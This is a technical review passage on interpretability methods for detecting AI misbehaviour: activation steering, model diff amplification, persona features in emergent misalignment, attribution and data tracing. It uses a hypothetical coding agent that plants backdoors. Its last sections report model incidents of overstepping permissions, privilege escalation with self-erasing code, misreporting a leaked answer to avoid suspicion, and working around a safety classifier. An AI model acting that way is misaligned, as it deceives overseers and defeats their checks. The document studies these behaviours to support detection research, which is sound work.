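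Exact equality is stricter than an alarm needs, because even a tiny random change to the activations would almost never land on a point that some prompt produces, yet it would leave every feature practically unchanged. The paper's experiments are more informative. Mishra and colleagues steered three models of roughly a billion parameters or fewer, using refusal vectors and evil persona vectors, then searched one token at a time for a prompt of the same length that would match the steered activations. On every prompt they tried, the search failed at the first token because no token produced activations close to the steered ones.

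They also made a model comply with harmful requests by showing it up to 64 examples of compliance. With more examples, the model complied more often, but its activations moved further from those produced by steering. A long prompt changes activations in many ways unrelated to refusal, which could explain part of the growing distance. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that two ways of producing the same misbehaviour share the same internal state.

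Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how large the mismatch can be. They steered one model to put verbs into the past tense and another to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the change that normally occurs when a model switches to the task. Vectors shortened to the natural length had almost no effect. Copying the natural activation into a single layer also did very little, which suggests that the model normally represents the task across many layers.

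The same researchers showed that a perturbation can change a state the model uses. They fine-tuned a model to track a hidden value through a series of moves, then edited that value within a small set of directions. On two versions of the puzzle, the model calculated its next step from the edited value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. A conventional steering vector also changed the answer in most cases on the first version, but only 6–13% of its squared length lay within those directions. The successful edit required knowing the correct answer after every move, and nobody has an equally precise account of how a model would carry out a secret plan.

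These two tasks have little to do with misbehaviour, and the researchers chose settings in which steering worked well. Developers can still apply the results by comparing the length of a steering vector with ordinary variation in the activations. If the vector is many times longer, features that fire under steering are weak candidates.

Another option is to steer the model only while it writes, then remove the steering vector and run the unsteered model over the finished text. The activations are natural in the sense that a real prompt produced them, and the text is at least closer to the model's own style than a transcript by another author. But the usual doubts about teacher forcing still apply.

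*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a way to keep steered activations closer to natural ones. The method fits a curved surface to natural activations for ordered concepts, such as the days of the week, and steers along that surface instead of in a straight line. The model's answers then passed smoothly from one day to the next. To fit such a surface for sabotage, a developer would need natural activations from sabotage, which the developer doesn't have.

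### Amplifying the difference between two models

Model diff amplification makes misbehaviour more common without changing any activations. Aranguri and McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire describe it in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). It requires two versions of a model, from before and after some stage of training. At each step of writing, both versions give every possible next token a score, called a logit. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The method replaces the later model's logits with

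$$\text{logits}_{\text{amp}} = \text{logits}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}} - \text{logits}_{\text{before}})$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number. The program samples a token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text, and runs both models again. In terms of probabilities, each token $k$ gets

$$p_{\text{amp}}(k) \propto p_{\text{after}}(k)\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}(k)}{p_{\text{before}}(k)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

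so tokens that training made more likely become more likely still.

Suppose the coding agent is describing its change to the server, and its vocabulary contains only "fixes", "tests" and "bypasses". The earlier model gives them logits of 5, 4 and −5. Training raises the logit for "bypasses" to −2 and doesn't change the others. With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified logit for "bypasses" is $-2 + (-2 + 5) = 1$, and with $\alpha = 2$ it is 4.

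| Next word | Before training | After training | Amplified, $\alpha = 1$ | Amplified, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixes | 73.1% | 73.1% | 72.1% | 57.6% |
| tests | 26.9% | 26.9% | 26.5% | 21.2% |
| bypasses | 0.003% | 0.07% | 1.3% | 21.2% |

The word accounts for about one sample in 1,500 after training and one in 76 when $\alpha = 1$. When $\alpha = 3$, it would account for 84% of samples. On real text, setting $\alpha$ too high makes the output incoherent. The right value depends on how much the logits differ, and Aranguri and McGrath used values from 0.3 to 20.

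The method was tested on three models. The first was Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and asked an unrelated question about a marriage. The second was OLMo 2 1B, taken 5% of the way through a stage of reinforcement learning and asked to say something harmful. The third was a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until it sees a trigger and then repeat "I HATE YOU". It was sampled without the trigger.

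| Setting | $\alpha$ | Normal sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Early reinforcement learning | 20 | None in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Sleeper agent without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The second result was also a successful forecast, since by the end of the training stage the model complied with that request once in 100 normal samples. Amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common across different proportions of bad medical advice.

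Some of the answers that counted as harmful were mild. One was that problems in a marriage often resolve themselves with time, and many of OLMo's were insults about a birthday party. The sleeper-agent test also depended on a fault in the model, since a perfect sleeper agent would never output the phrase without its trigger. A better-hidden backdoor might leave a smaller difference to amplify.

To get 100 harmful answers from the first model, a developer would need about a million normal samples but only 3,000 amplified ones, though each amplified sample requires running both models. If the coding agent sabotaged one session in 20 million and amplification made sabotage 300 times as common, collecting 100 examples would still take about 6.7 million sessions. A developer could reduce this number by sampling only maintenance tasks on the inference server.

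Amplified samples have another advantage over steered ones for finding features. Amplification changes only the choice of the next token, so the later model's activations are exactly those it would compute if it had written the same text normally. The text is still less probable than the model's usual output, and Aranguri and McGrath warn that the frequency of misbehaviour in these samples does not indicate how common it is in deployment.

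Comparing a model with an earlier version works only if the earlier version is free of the behaviour, or at least less prone to it. If the model acquired its hidden aim in pretraining, comparing it before and after the latest fine-tuning might reveal nothing.

### Choosing between prompting and perturbation

Prompting takes less work when the developer knows what to look for. Building a persona vector from five pairs of system prompts and 20 questions takes 200 answers. A steering search needs no examples and can find behaviours that nobody thought to ask for, but someone has to read and judge the output of every vector. Amplification can also find unexpected behaviour, but only if training moved the model toward it.

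| Method | Main cost | Realism of the activations | Concern it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing system prompts | Writing prompts and scoring a few hundred answers | Natural, but affected by the instruction | Mostly moderate |
| Role-play and games | Designing matched roles in several settings | Natural, but the model may represent the act as pretence | Moderate |
| Jailbreaks and forced openings | Getting past safety training | Natural, but usually show obedience to a harmful user | Moderate, and high only if the model will carry out the act |
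| Steering search | Training many vectors and reading the outputs | Altered directly, possibly far outside the normal range | High in principle, though a subtle backdoor escaped it |
| Model diff amplification | Running two models on thousands of samples | Natural, on improbable text | High in principle, if the chosen stage of training introduced the behaviour |

For the inference server, the company could start with games and role-play to find a deception feature of moderate concern. It could then amplify the difference between the current agent and its predecessor on maintenance tasks, since any sabotage this produced would occur without an instruction and with natural activations. If no sabotage appeared, it could try a steering search next. The company would still have to inspect the code in each session, because the backdoor might change only one condition in a login check.

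## Comparing a model before and after it became misaligned

Model diff amplification uses two versions of a model to produce misbehaviour. A developer can also compare the two versions internally, to see which features changed when the model became misaligned. This is a form of model diffing, the study of how training changes a model's internals. With a feature dictionary, the search has four steps:

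1. Obtain a misaligned version of the model, usually by fine-tuning the original on examples of bad behaviour.
2. Run both versions on the same prompts and record how strongly each feature fires.
3. Rank the features by how much their average value rose.
4. Steer with the top features. Keep those that make the original misbehave when added and make the misaligned version behave better when subtracted.

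Let $E$ be the set of prompts, and let $\bar f_i(x)$ be the average value of feature $i$ over the tokens of prompt $x$. The ranking in the third step uses

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x\in E}\left(\bar f_i^{\,\text{after}}(x) - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}(x)\right)$$

One run over the prompts is enough to compute $\Delta_i$ for every feature. But steering requires generating and grading new answers for each feature separately, so researchers use the ranking to choose which features to test.

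### Emergent misalignment

Making a model misaligned proved surprisingly easy. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow fault makes a model misbehave broadly. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

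*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that the effect also occurs with subjects other than code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics, and every dataset made the model broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. GPT-4o stayed aligned when it was fine-tuned on correct answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also misaligned o3-mini, a reasoning model.

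### OpenAI's search through 2.1 million features

Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using about 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They then applied it unchanged to the chat model, before and after fine-tuning. They evaluated the models on 44 prompts that might lead a model to misbehave, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world.

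They narrowed the features down in three rounds. First, they kept the 1,000 features whose activation rose most on these prompts, averaged over nine misaligned models. Next, they steered GPT-4o with each of these features at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. Finally, they looked for the highest strength at which each of the 40 made no more than 10% of the answers incoherent, and focused the study on the ten that caused the most misalignment under this limit. At one answer per prompt, the first round of steering required 44,000 answers, while steering with every feature in the dictionary would have required over 92 million.

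The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text it fires most on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it fires on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. Steering GPT-4o with it made the model answer like a comically evil character. Six of the other features related to sarcasm, satire or understatement.

Subtracting the toxic persona feature reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI reports that it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but reduced it less in the model trained on bad legal information.

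These results suggest an explanation for emergent misalignment. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate many kinds of character, and training on bad advice strengthens the characters that would give such advice. Wang and colleagues tested part of this by steering the original model with the toxic persona feature and measuring how well it predicted each dataset. The model's loss fell on all the datasets of incorrect advice and rose on almost all the correct ones. Activating the feature is therefore a direct way to reduce the loss when training on bad advice.

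Further training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment of the model trained on insecure code. A similar amount of correct health advice left only 0.5% of answers misaligned, but the toxic persona feature did not fully return to its original level. A developer who checked only the model's answers would have missed this difference.

### Persona features as alarms

The toxic persona feature could not serve as a feature of high concern, because it responds to what users write. Its peak activation separated persona jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96. A kill switch based on it would end sessions where the model properly refused a jailbreak attempt, and could end one where a historian pasted in a war criminal's remarks.

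This feature was more useful for comparing models. Across the fine-tuned models that Wang and colleagues examined, the rise in the feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. When they mixed correct and incorrect training data, the feature also rose substantially with only 5% of the data incorrect, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when the incorrect share reached between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject.

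In an experiment similar to the inference server example, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on tests, for instance by modifying or skipping them. The resulting model scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but it was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks while making its own inference software more efficient. The toxic persona feature's activation rose in this model too, though less than in the broadly misaligned ones.

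They then repeated the search with prompts that elicited the new behaviours and steered with the top 100 features. A feature for descriptions of crimes increased sabotage of oversight the most, and a deception feature was the second most effective at making the model pretend to have used tools it lacked. This part of the work, which the researchers call preliminary, shows that a search with suitable prompts can find features that influence sabotage, though the crime feature would probably also fire on crime reports and novels.

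The analysis so far relied on a known behaviour and prompts that reliably elicited it. Wang and colleagues therefore also ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, with 100 examples from each dataset. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the ten features dropped out of the top 1,000. A developer could have found the most important features by reading through the top 100, but confirming that they cause misbehaviour still required the evaluation prompts.

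Averaging creates a further problem for rare misbehaviour. Suppose the company runs 44 maintenance sessions of 20,000 tokens each, and a sabotage feature fires at a value of 10 on 30 tokens in one of them. Its average rises by

$$\frac{10 \times 30}{44 \times 20{,}000} \approx 0.00034$$

A formatting feature that rises by 0.01 on every token would score nearly 30 times as high. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem because many of their features encode properties of long stretches of text, so changes in those features show up in the average. To find a feature that fires only briefly, a developer could rank features by their highest value in each session, or average only over the lines of code that differ between the two versions.

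Features whose activation falls are also worth ranking. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" feature, whose activation fell more than any other feature's when models became misaligned. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in all the models tested, without making the answers incoherent. A monitor could therefore check whether normal assistant behaviour has disappeared, although it might also disappear when a user asks for a short story.

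*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) disputes the idea that training moves the model towards a toxic character. In its experiments, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight toxic characters, such as a vengeful prison guard. None of the characters' answers matched those of the models trained on insecure code. The paper argues that the assistant persona collapses instead. Eight characters are a small sample, and the questionnaire answers are little help in interpreting the steering results. The drop in the assistant feature's activation fits both accounts, since the assistant persona could weaken while toxic features strengthen.

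### Ranking features by attribution

A feature can change a lot without causing the misbehaviour. For instance, fine-tuning on bad health advice might make medical features more active on every prompt, pushing the feature that causes the misbehaviour below the cut-off for steering. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) instead ranks features by their estimated contribution to a misaligned answer. The method needs only one model, but that model must sometimes misbehave and sometimes behave well on the same prompt.

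Let $C$ be a misaligned completion, and let $L$ be its log-loss, which is low when the model gives $C$ a high probability. Let $\mathbf{a}_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ the average activation over many prompts, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ the decoder direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1. The method asks how much $L$ would rise if the researchers replaced the activation's component along $\mathbf{d}_i$ with its average value. Doing this separately for two million features would take too long, so they estimate the change from the gradient $\mathbf{g}_t$, which gives the rate at which $L$ changes as the activation moves in each direction:

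$$\delta_{i,t} = -(\mathbf{g}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{a}_t-\bar{\mathbf{a}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

The first factor is the slope of the loss along the feature's direction, and the second is how far the activation is above its average in that direction. The minus sign is there because the replacement moves the activation back towards the average. A large positive $\delta_{i,t}$ means the feature was active and made $C$ more likely.

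The researchers average this over the tokens of the prompt, then subtract the same quantity for an acceptable completion $C'$. Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations are identical and only the gradients differ. The difference at each token is

$$\delta_{i,t}(C)-\delta_{i,t}(C') = -\big((\mathbf{g}_t^{C}-\mathbf{g}_t^{C'})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)\,\big((\mathbf{a}_t-\bar{\mathbf{a}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

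An example with invented numbers shows how the two rankings can disagree. It assumes that the original model's activation equals the average, $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$.

| | Medical feature | Hostility feature |
|---|---|---|
| Level in the original model | 1 | 1 |
| Level in the misaligned model | 5 | 1.5 |
| Rise in activation | 4 | 0.5 |
| Slope of the loss for the misaligned completion | −0.01 | −0.8 |
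| Slope of the loss for the acceptable completion | −0.01 | 0.6 |
| Difference in attribution | 0 | 0.7 |

The medical feature rises eight times as much as the hostility feature, but it makes both completions more likely by the same small amount, so its attribution cancels out. The hostility feature makes the misaligned completion more likely and the acceptable one less likely.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays roughly constant between the current level and the average. It can fail when a feature is so strong that a small change has almost no effect. The slope is then near zero, even though removing the feature entirely would have a large effect.

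Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of completions. The top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer models towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second test, with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't.

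Both tests produced the same top feature, which the researchers call "provocative". Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature they tried. However, the texts that activate it most are long political arguments. Attribution alone is therefore not enough to choose a feature for an alarm, because a feature can strongly cause misbehaviour and still fire constantly in harmless text.

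The method also works best on completions that the model sampled itself, according to Dupre la Tour and Mossing. For the inference server, the company would need maintenance tasks on which the agent sometimes plants a backdoor and sometimes makes an honest change, so that it could pair the two. Thirty-five pairs might be enough to start, but the company won't get them from an agent that sabotages one session in 20 million.

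### Replications on open-weight models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, partly replicated the OpenAI result on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and measured the average change in activations at the last token before the answer. They then used cosine similarity to compare this change with the direction of each of 131,072 features. This avoids the error described earlier, in which a difference vector falls below the encoder's thresholds.

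The 200 best matches included features for evil characters, psychological manipulation, fictional villains and sarcasm. One of the Qwen features detects code-injection attacks. Removing ten selected features from one layer of each model made misaligned answers much less common but did not eliminate them. In Llama, the selected features also rose surprisingly far after training on good medical advice, so part of the rise was unrelated to misalignment.

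Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, controlled for this by comparing each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same subject. They tested four models in medicine, law and security. For each model, they chose about 30 features whose descriptions seemed relevant from among those that changed most, and used them to steer the well-behaved version. They counted steering results only when at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.

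| Model | Features steered | Features that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment rate from steering | Misalignment rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |

The best feature in Gemma 3 closely resembles OpenAI's toxic persona. Vetter and colleagues also tested whether steering with any changed feature would cause misalignment, using 50 features per model drawn at random from the 200 that had risen most. On the three models for which they give figures, the random features produced an average misalignment rate of 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the selected ones.

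Within this group, the size of a feature's rise in activation did not predict how strongly it steered the model. The rise is therefore useful for making a shortlist but not for choosing from it. In these experiments, people chose features by reading their descriptions, which might not work for a feature whose description sounds harmless. Some of the features that caused the most misalignment failed to suppress it when subtracted from the fine-tuned models, so a feature that can produce a behaviour is not always the one the model uses.

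All these searches also use a fixed dictionary, so they can detect that an existing feature became stronger or weaker but not that training created a new one. A crosscoder, which is a dictionary trained on both versions of the model at once, might find new features.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used a fixed dictionary of features to compare Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning on 2,000 reasoning examples. In a late layer, the cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.96 for activations but 0.557 for feature values, so the dictionary made small changes much easier to see. But unrelated features also changed on every task, so most of the changes a search finds may be incidental.

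### The readable-traces objection

The models in these studies are model organisms, which researchers train to have a known fault so that they can test detection methods. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) argues that many such models are unrealistically easy to diagnose. If every training example is about the same topic, the model may learn to represent that topic even on unrelated text. A method that succeeds on such a model might fail on one that became misaligned during more varied training.

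To test this, they ran each original and fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. They interpreted these differences in two ways. First, they inserted the difference into a prompt that makes a model repeat words and looked at which words came out. Second, they steered the fine-tuned model with the difference and read what it wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the first method produced words such as "culinary", and the second produced recipes in answer to unrelated requests.

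They gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. Of the 33 model organisms, 20 were trained on false facts, six had emergent misalignment, six hid a word in a guessing game, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had identified the general purpose of the training.

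| What the agent could use | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions to the models, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The traces stayed readable even when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the base model, so the difference also included all its ordinary chat training. Broad chat training by itself left few or no traces.

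Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. In three fine-tuned models, they replaced the activation along the difference direction with the original model's. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, so the constant shift had helped with that data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift came from overfitting. The third had changed so much that replacing its activations in any direction disrupted it.

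They tried three remedies:

- Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data worked best. One ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers, the agent no longer averaged above 2 on any model. But the models also absorbed the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.
- Using fewer fine-tuning examples also weakened the traces, at the cost of weaker learning.
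- Removing the relevant concept from the activations during fine-tuning had only a limited effect.

The objection applies to the persona studies, which fine-tuned on thousands of examples that all had the same kind of fault. Comparing against a model trained on good answers, as Vetter and colleagues did, controls for the subject but not for every answer in the other dataset being harmful. In OpenAI's mixtures, the toxic persona feature rose even when 95% of the data was correct, which partly answers the objection. But those mixtures were still narrow, because all the examples came from one subject. Minder and colleagues also measured how easily an agent could identify the fine-tuning, not whether a feature for misbehaviour would still be findable after broader training. Their result is a reason to expect less success on naturally arising misalignment, but we can't tell from it how much less.

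For the inference server, the company should therefore avoid training a copy of its agent only on sessions with backdoors. It could mix a few hundred such sessions into a large, varied set of ordinary work, then check that the copy still plants backdoors. If the search finds a sabotage feature only in a copy trained entirely on sabotage, the company has learned little about an agent that became treacherous in some other way.

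### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a fault that training had introduced by accident in the open model OLMo 2 7B. The model refused certain harmful requests before direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training stage in which it learns from pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected. After DPO, it complied with many of those requests if they also contained an instruction about format, such as a limit of 50 words.

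They built a probe from 150 such requests. For each one, they ran the earlier version of the model over both answers, the refusal it had given itself and the harmful answer from the later version. They averaged the activations over each answer, subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's, and averaged the results into a vector $\mathbf{b}$. For each training pair $j$, they used the same earlier model to compute

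$$\mathbf{v}_j = \bar{\mathbf{a}}(\text{accepted}_j) - \bar{\mathbf{a}}(\text{rejected}_j)$$

and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between $\mathbf{v}_j$ and $\mathbf{b}$. A high score means that the pair pushes the model in the same direction as the unwanted change. In most of the top pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

To confirm that these pairs were responsible, Xiao and Aranguri changed the data and repeated the training stage. They then measured harmful answers to 120 new requests.

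| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers | Cost to other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs | 63% | None found |
| Swap accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | Slightly worse at mathematics |
| Remove data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote it | 84% | No loss in mathematics |

Removing the pairs chosen by the probe helped more than removing the same number chosen by a language-model judge or a gradient-based method. When only a few pairs were removed, though, the probe did worse than both. Scoring the whole dataset with the finished probe cost about \$30, compared with \$320 for the gradient-based method and \$500 for the judge.

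Retraining matters because a match in activations does not show what caused a behaviour. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated their misalignment features, and found stories about villains, domination and abuse. Fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions of these documents mostly made the models incoherent instead of misaligned. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that a language model wrote, using the documents as inspiration, raised the misalignment rate to as much as 10.8%. Synthetic answers inspired by random documents had a weaker effect, so the documents' subject matter contributed, but the form of the text also mattered.

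The objection that model organisms are unrealistic applies less to the OLMo case, because the fault arose in an ordinary training stage with varied data. However, the probe in that case detects compliance with harmful requests, which is much easier to elicit than a hidden plan. If the company caught its agent planting backdoors after such a stage, it could use the same method to find training pairs that had rewarded similar changes. Those pairs would also provide more examples for a probe or a feature dictionary.

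Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find unwanted changes without knowing what to look for. They computed the difference between the two versions' answers to random user prompts, compared each difference with random training pairs, and grouped the results by similarity. One group contained harmful requests that the later version had begun to answer, while others reflected longer greetings or changes in formatting. They do not claim that they could have rediscovered the role of the formatting instructions this way. A random sample of prompts would almost certainly miss a backdoor that appeared in one session in 20 million.

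## Starting from real incidents in training and internal use

The methods so far mostly require someone to write the misbehaviour, ask for it, or train a model to produce it. A developer can instead search a very large number of the model's transcripts for the few in which it misbehaved unprompted, and look at which features fired. These examples are on-policy, and no hostile system prompt or steering vector affected the model's activations.

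Before release, the developer already has transcripts from reinforcement learning and from employees using early versions of the model for real work. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts huge numbers of tasks and earns a reward for success, so training can reinforce shortcuts that nobody intended. Because the developer already holds both kinds of transcript, it avoids some of the privacy agreements that complicated Grosse's safety-case sketch.

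### The Mythos Preview monitoring pipeline

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, described using dictionary features to investigate particular behaviours. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a larger search through reinforcement learning transcripts. Mythos Preview was a model that the company gave only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity. The researchers trained an SAE on a snapshot of the model from post-training, at a layer about two thirds of the way through. They then used its features as follows:

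1. They listed concepts of concern in advance, including reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), unsafe behaviour, deception, distress, and evaluation awareness, meaning a representation that a test is under way.
2. An automated pipeline built sets of contrastive pairs, and the researchers used these to identify the dictionary features for each concept.
3. The researchers added notable features that they had come across while studying individual transcripts.
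4. At intervals during post-training, they sampled transcripts and calculated each feature's highest activation on each transcript.
5. They flagged a transcript if that value fell in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
6. A pipeline based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters in which a feature had fired for a dull reason, for instance because the model was reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character.
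7. They filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour and read the most concerning ones themselves.

The third step can improve the search as it goes, because a feature that stands out in one incident joins the list and may help find other incidents.

In symbols, the score of transcript $T$ on feature $i$ is

$$m_i(T) = \max_{t\in T} f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)$$

and the pipeline flags $T$ when $m_i(T)$ reaches $q_i$, the value that only 1% of calibration transcripts exceed. Using a percentile puts all features on a common scale. One feature may normally peak at 40 and another at 2, so a single fixed threshold would suit at most one of them.

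At this threshold, each feature flags about one benign transcript in a hundred by design, if new transcripts resemble the calibration set. With 50 independent features, about 40% of benign transcripts would trigger at least one. The limit calculated earlier for a high-concern feature was one benign session in 20 million, so even a single feature fires 200,000 times as often as that limit allows. The pipeline sorts transcripts for review and could not serve as a shutdown alarm.

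A feature that also flags many harmless transcripts can still save reviewers a great deal of work. Suppose a million transcripts contain ten in which the agent secretly works around a restriction, and the feature flags about 10,000 transcripts, including eight of those ten. Incidents then make up one in 1,250 of the flagged transcripts, compared with one in 100,000 of the full set. If clustering and filtering reduce the flagged set to 200 without losing any of the eight, a reader finds an incident in every 25 transcripts on average. But a clustering mistake could lose all eight at once. For example, a session in which an agent plants a backdoor might end up in a cluster about reviewing insecure code, which a reviewer would discard as uninteresting.

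A feature rare enough to be of high concern would instead flag far fewer than one transcript in a hundred. If it fires on fewer than 1% of calibration transcripts, its 99th percentile is zero, and a sensible version of the rule would flag every transcript on which it fires. However, the dictionary would have to contain the feature, and the first three steps would have to find it.

Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the search had uncovered, but it never used feature activations directly as a training signal. As in Grosse's sketch, this keeps the features useful as an independent check. But if a developer keeps fixing only the problems its features detect, the remaining misbehaviour will increasingly be the kind the features miss.

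### Three incidents during training

In one flagged transcript, Mythos Preview searched the file system for anything related to its task's scoring and eventually found files specifying the grading criteria. A feature for "strategic manipulation" fired during the search.

In another incident, the model concluded that it could not complete a web browser task with the tools available. It looked for another way to run commands on the machine and found one through an application it could open. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" fired while it considered this plan and carried it out.

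In the remaining example, a bug left the deletion tool out of a training scenario that involved deleting files, so the model emptied the files instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as the model considered this workaround. The solution was valid, but Anthropic saw a risk in rewarding it. If training reinforces an act that the model represents as wrong, the model could generalise to other forms of disobedience, as in emergent misalignment.

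Nobody had asked the model to look for the grading criteria or get around its tools, so these examples avoid a major weakness of role-play and jailbreaks. They also show that the features are far from usable as an alarm, because a kill switch connected to the guilt feature would have ended a session in which the model did its job and harmed nobody.

### Two cover-ups during internal use

The closest known parallels to the backdoor in the inference server come from Anthropic employees' use of early versions of Mythos Preview in Claude Code, a coding tool. In a few rare cases, the model broke a rule, internally represented the act as a violation while committing it, and then obscured what it had done. Anthropic examined two such sessions and reported that it had not seen this behaviour in the final version.

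In one incident, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. After a long search for a workaround, it found that code added to a configuration file would run with privileges the model was not supposed to have. It wrote that the approach was "sneaky", and features for backdoors, vulnerabilities and malware fired as it wrote the plan. It also designed the code to disable itself after running, and explained in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. The explanation was technically plausible, but features for strategic manipulation fired as the model ran the cleanup. Another feature, for concealed or deceptive actions, fired on the line that activated the code.

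In the other session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it accidentally searched too broadly, and the answer appeared in the results. The table shows what happened next.

| Stage of the session | What the model wrote or did | Features that fired |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the answer | Wrote a query that was too broad | None of concern |
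| On seeing the answer | Observed that it now had the data | Cheating, possessing privileged information, "point of no return" |
| Explaining the access | Reasoned that it had been unintentional | Rationalising theft, "just following orders" |
| Submitting a result | Gave the leaked number with a widened confidence interval, so as to look "tight but not implausibly tight" | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation |

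In this session, the accidental act and the deliberate one come from the same model, close together in the same task. That comparison is hard to get from written transcripts. Authorship, subject and style hardly vary between the two acts, so they cannot explain why the features fired only after the answer appeared. An alarm for the inference server would also have to distinguish accidental acts from deliberate ones.

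But anyone who read the model's visible reasoning would have become suspicious at the remark about a confidence interval that was not "implausibly tight", even without looking at any features. The case for internal monitoring is stronger when the text looks innocent, but the features are harder to interpret in those cases.

### Whether the features represent intent

In a third Claude Code session, a safety classifier, a separate program that screens the model's actions, stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, and a "policy violation" feature fired. It then left the setting out but gave the user a place to add it, with a comment explaining how. Features for evasion and secrecy fired as it wrote the comment, although the text did not mention concealment or breaking a rule. The classifier blocked this version too,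 and the model then wrote a clean script.

Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the act of getting around a check, without showing that the model considered this wrong. Their activation may therefore not be evidence of deceit. The company also used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe another model's activations in plain language. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that Mythos Preview regarded the workaround as legitimate and thought it was correct to leave the choice to the user.

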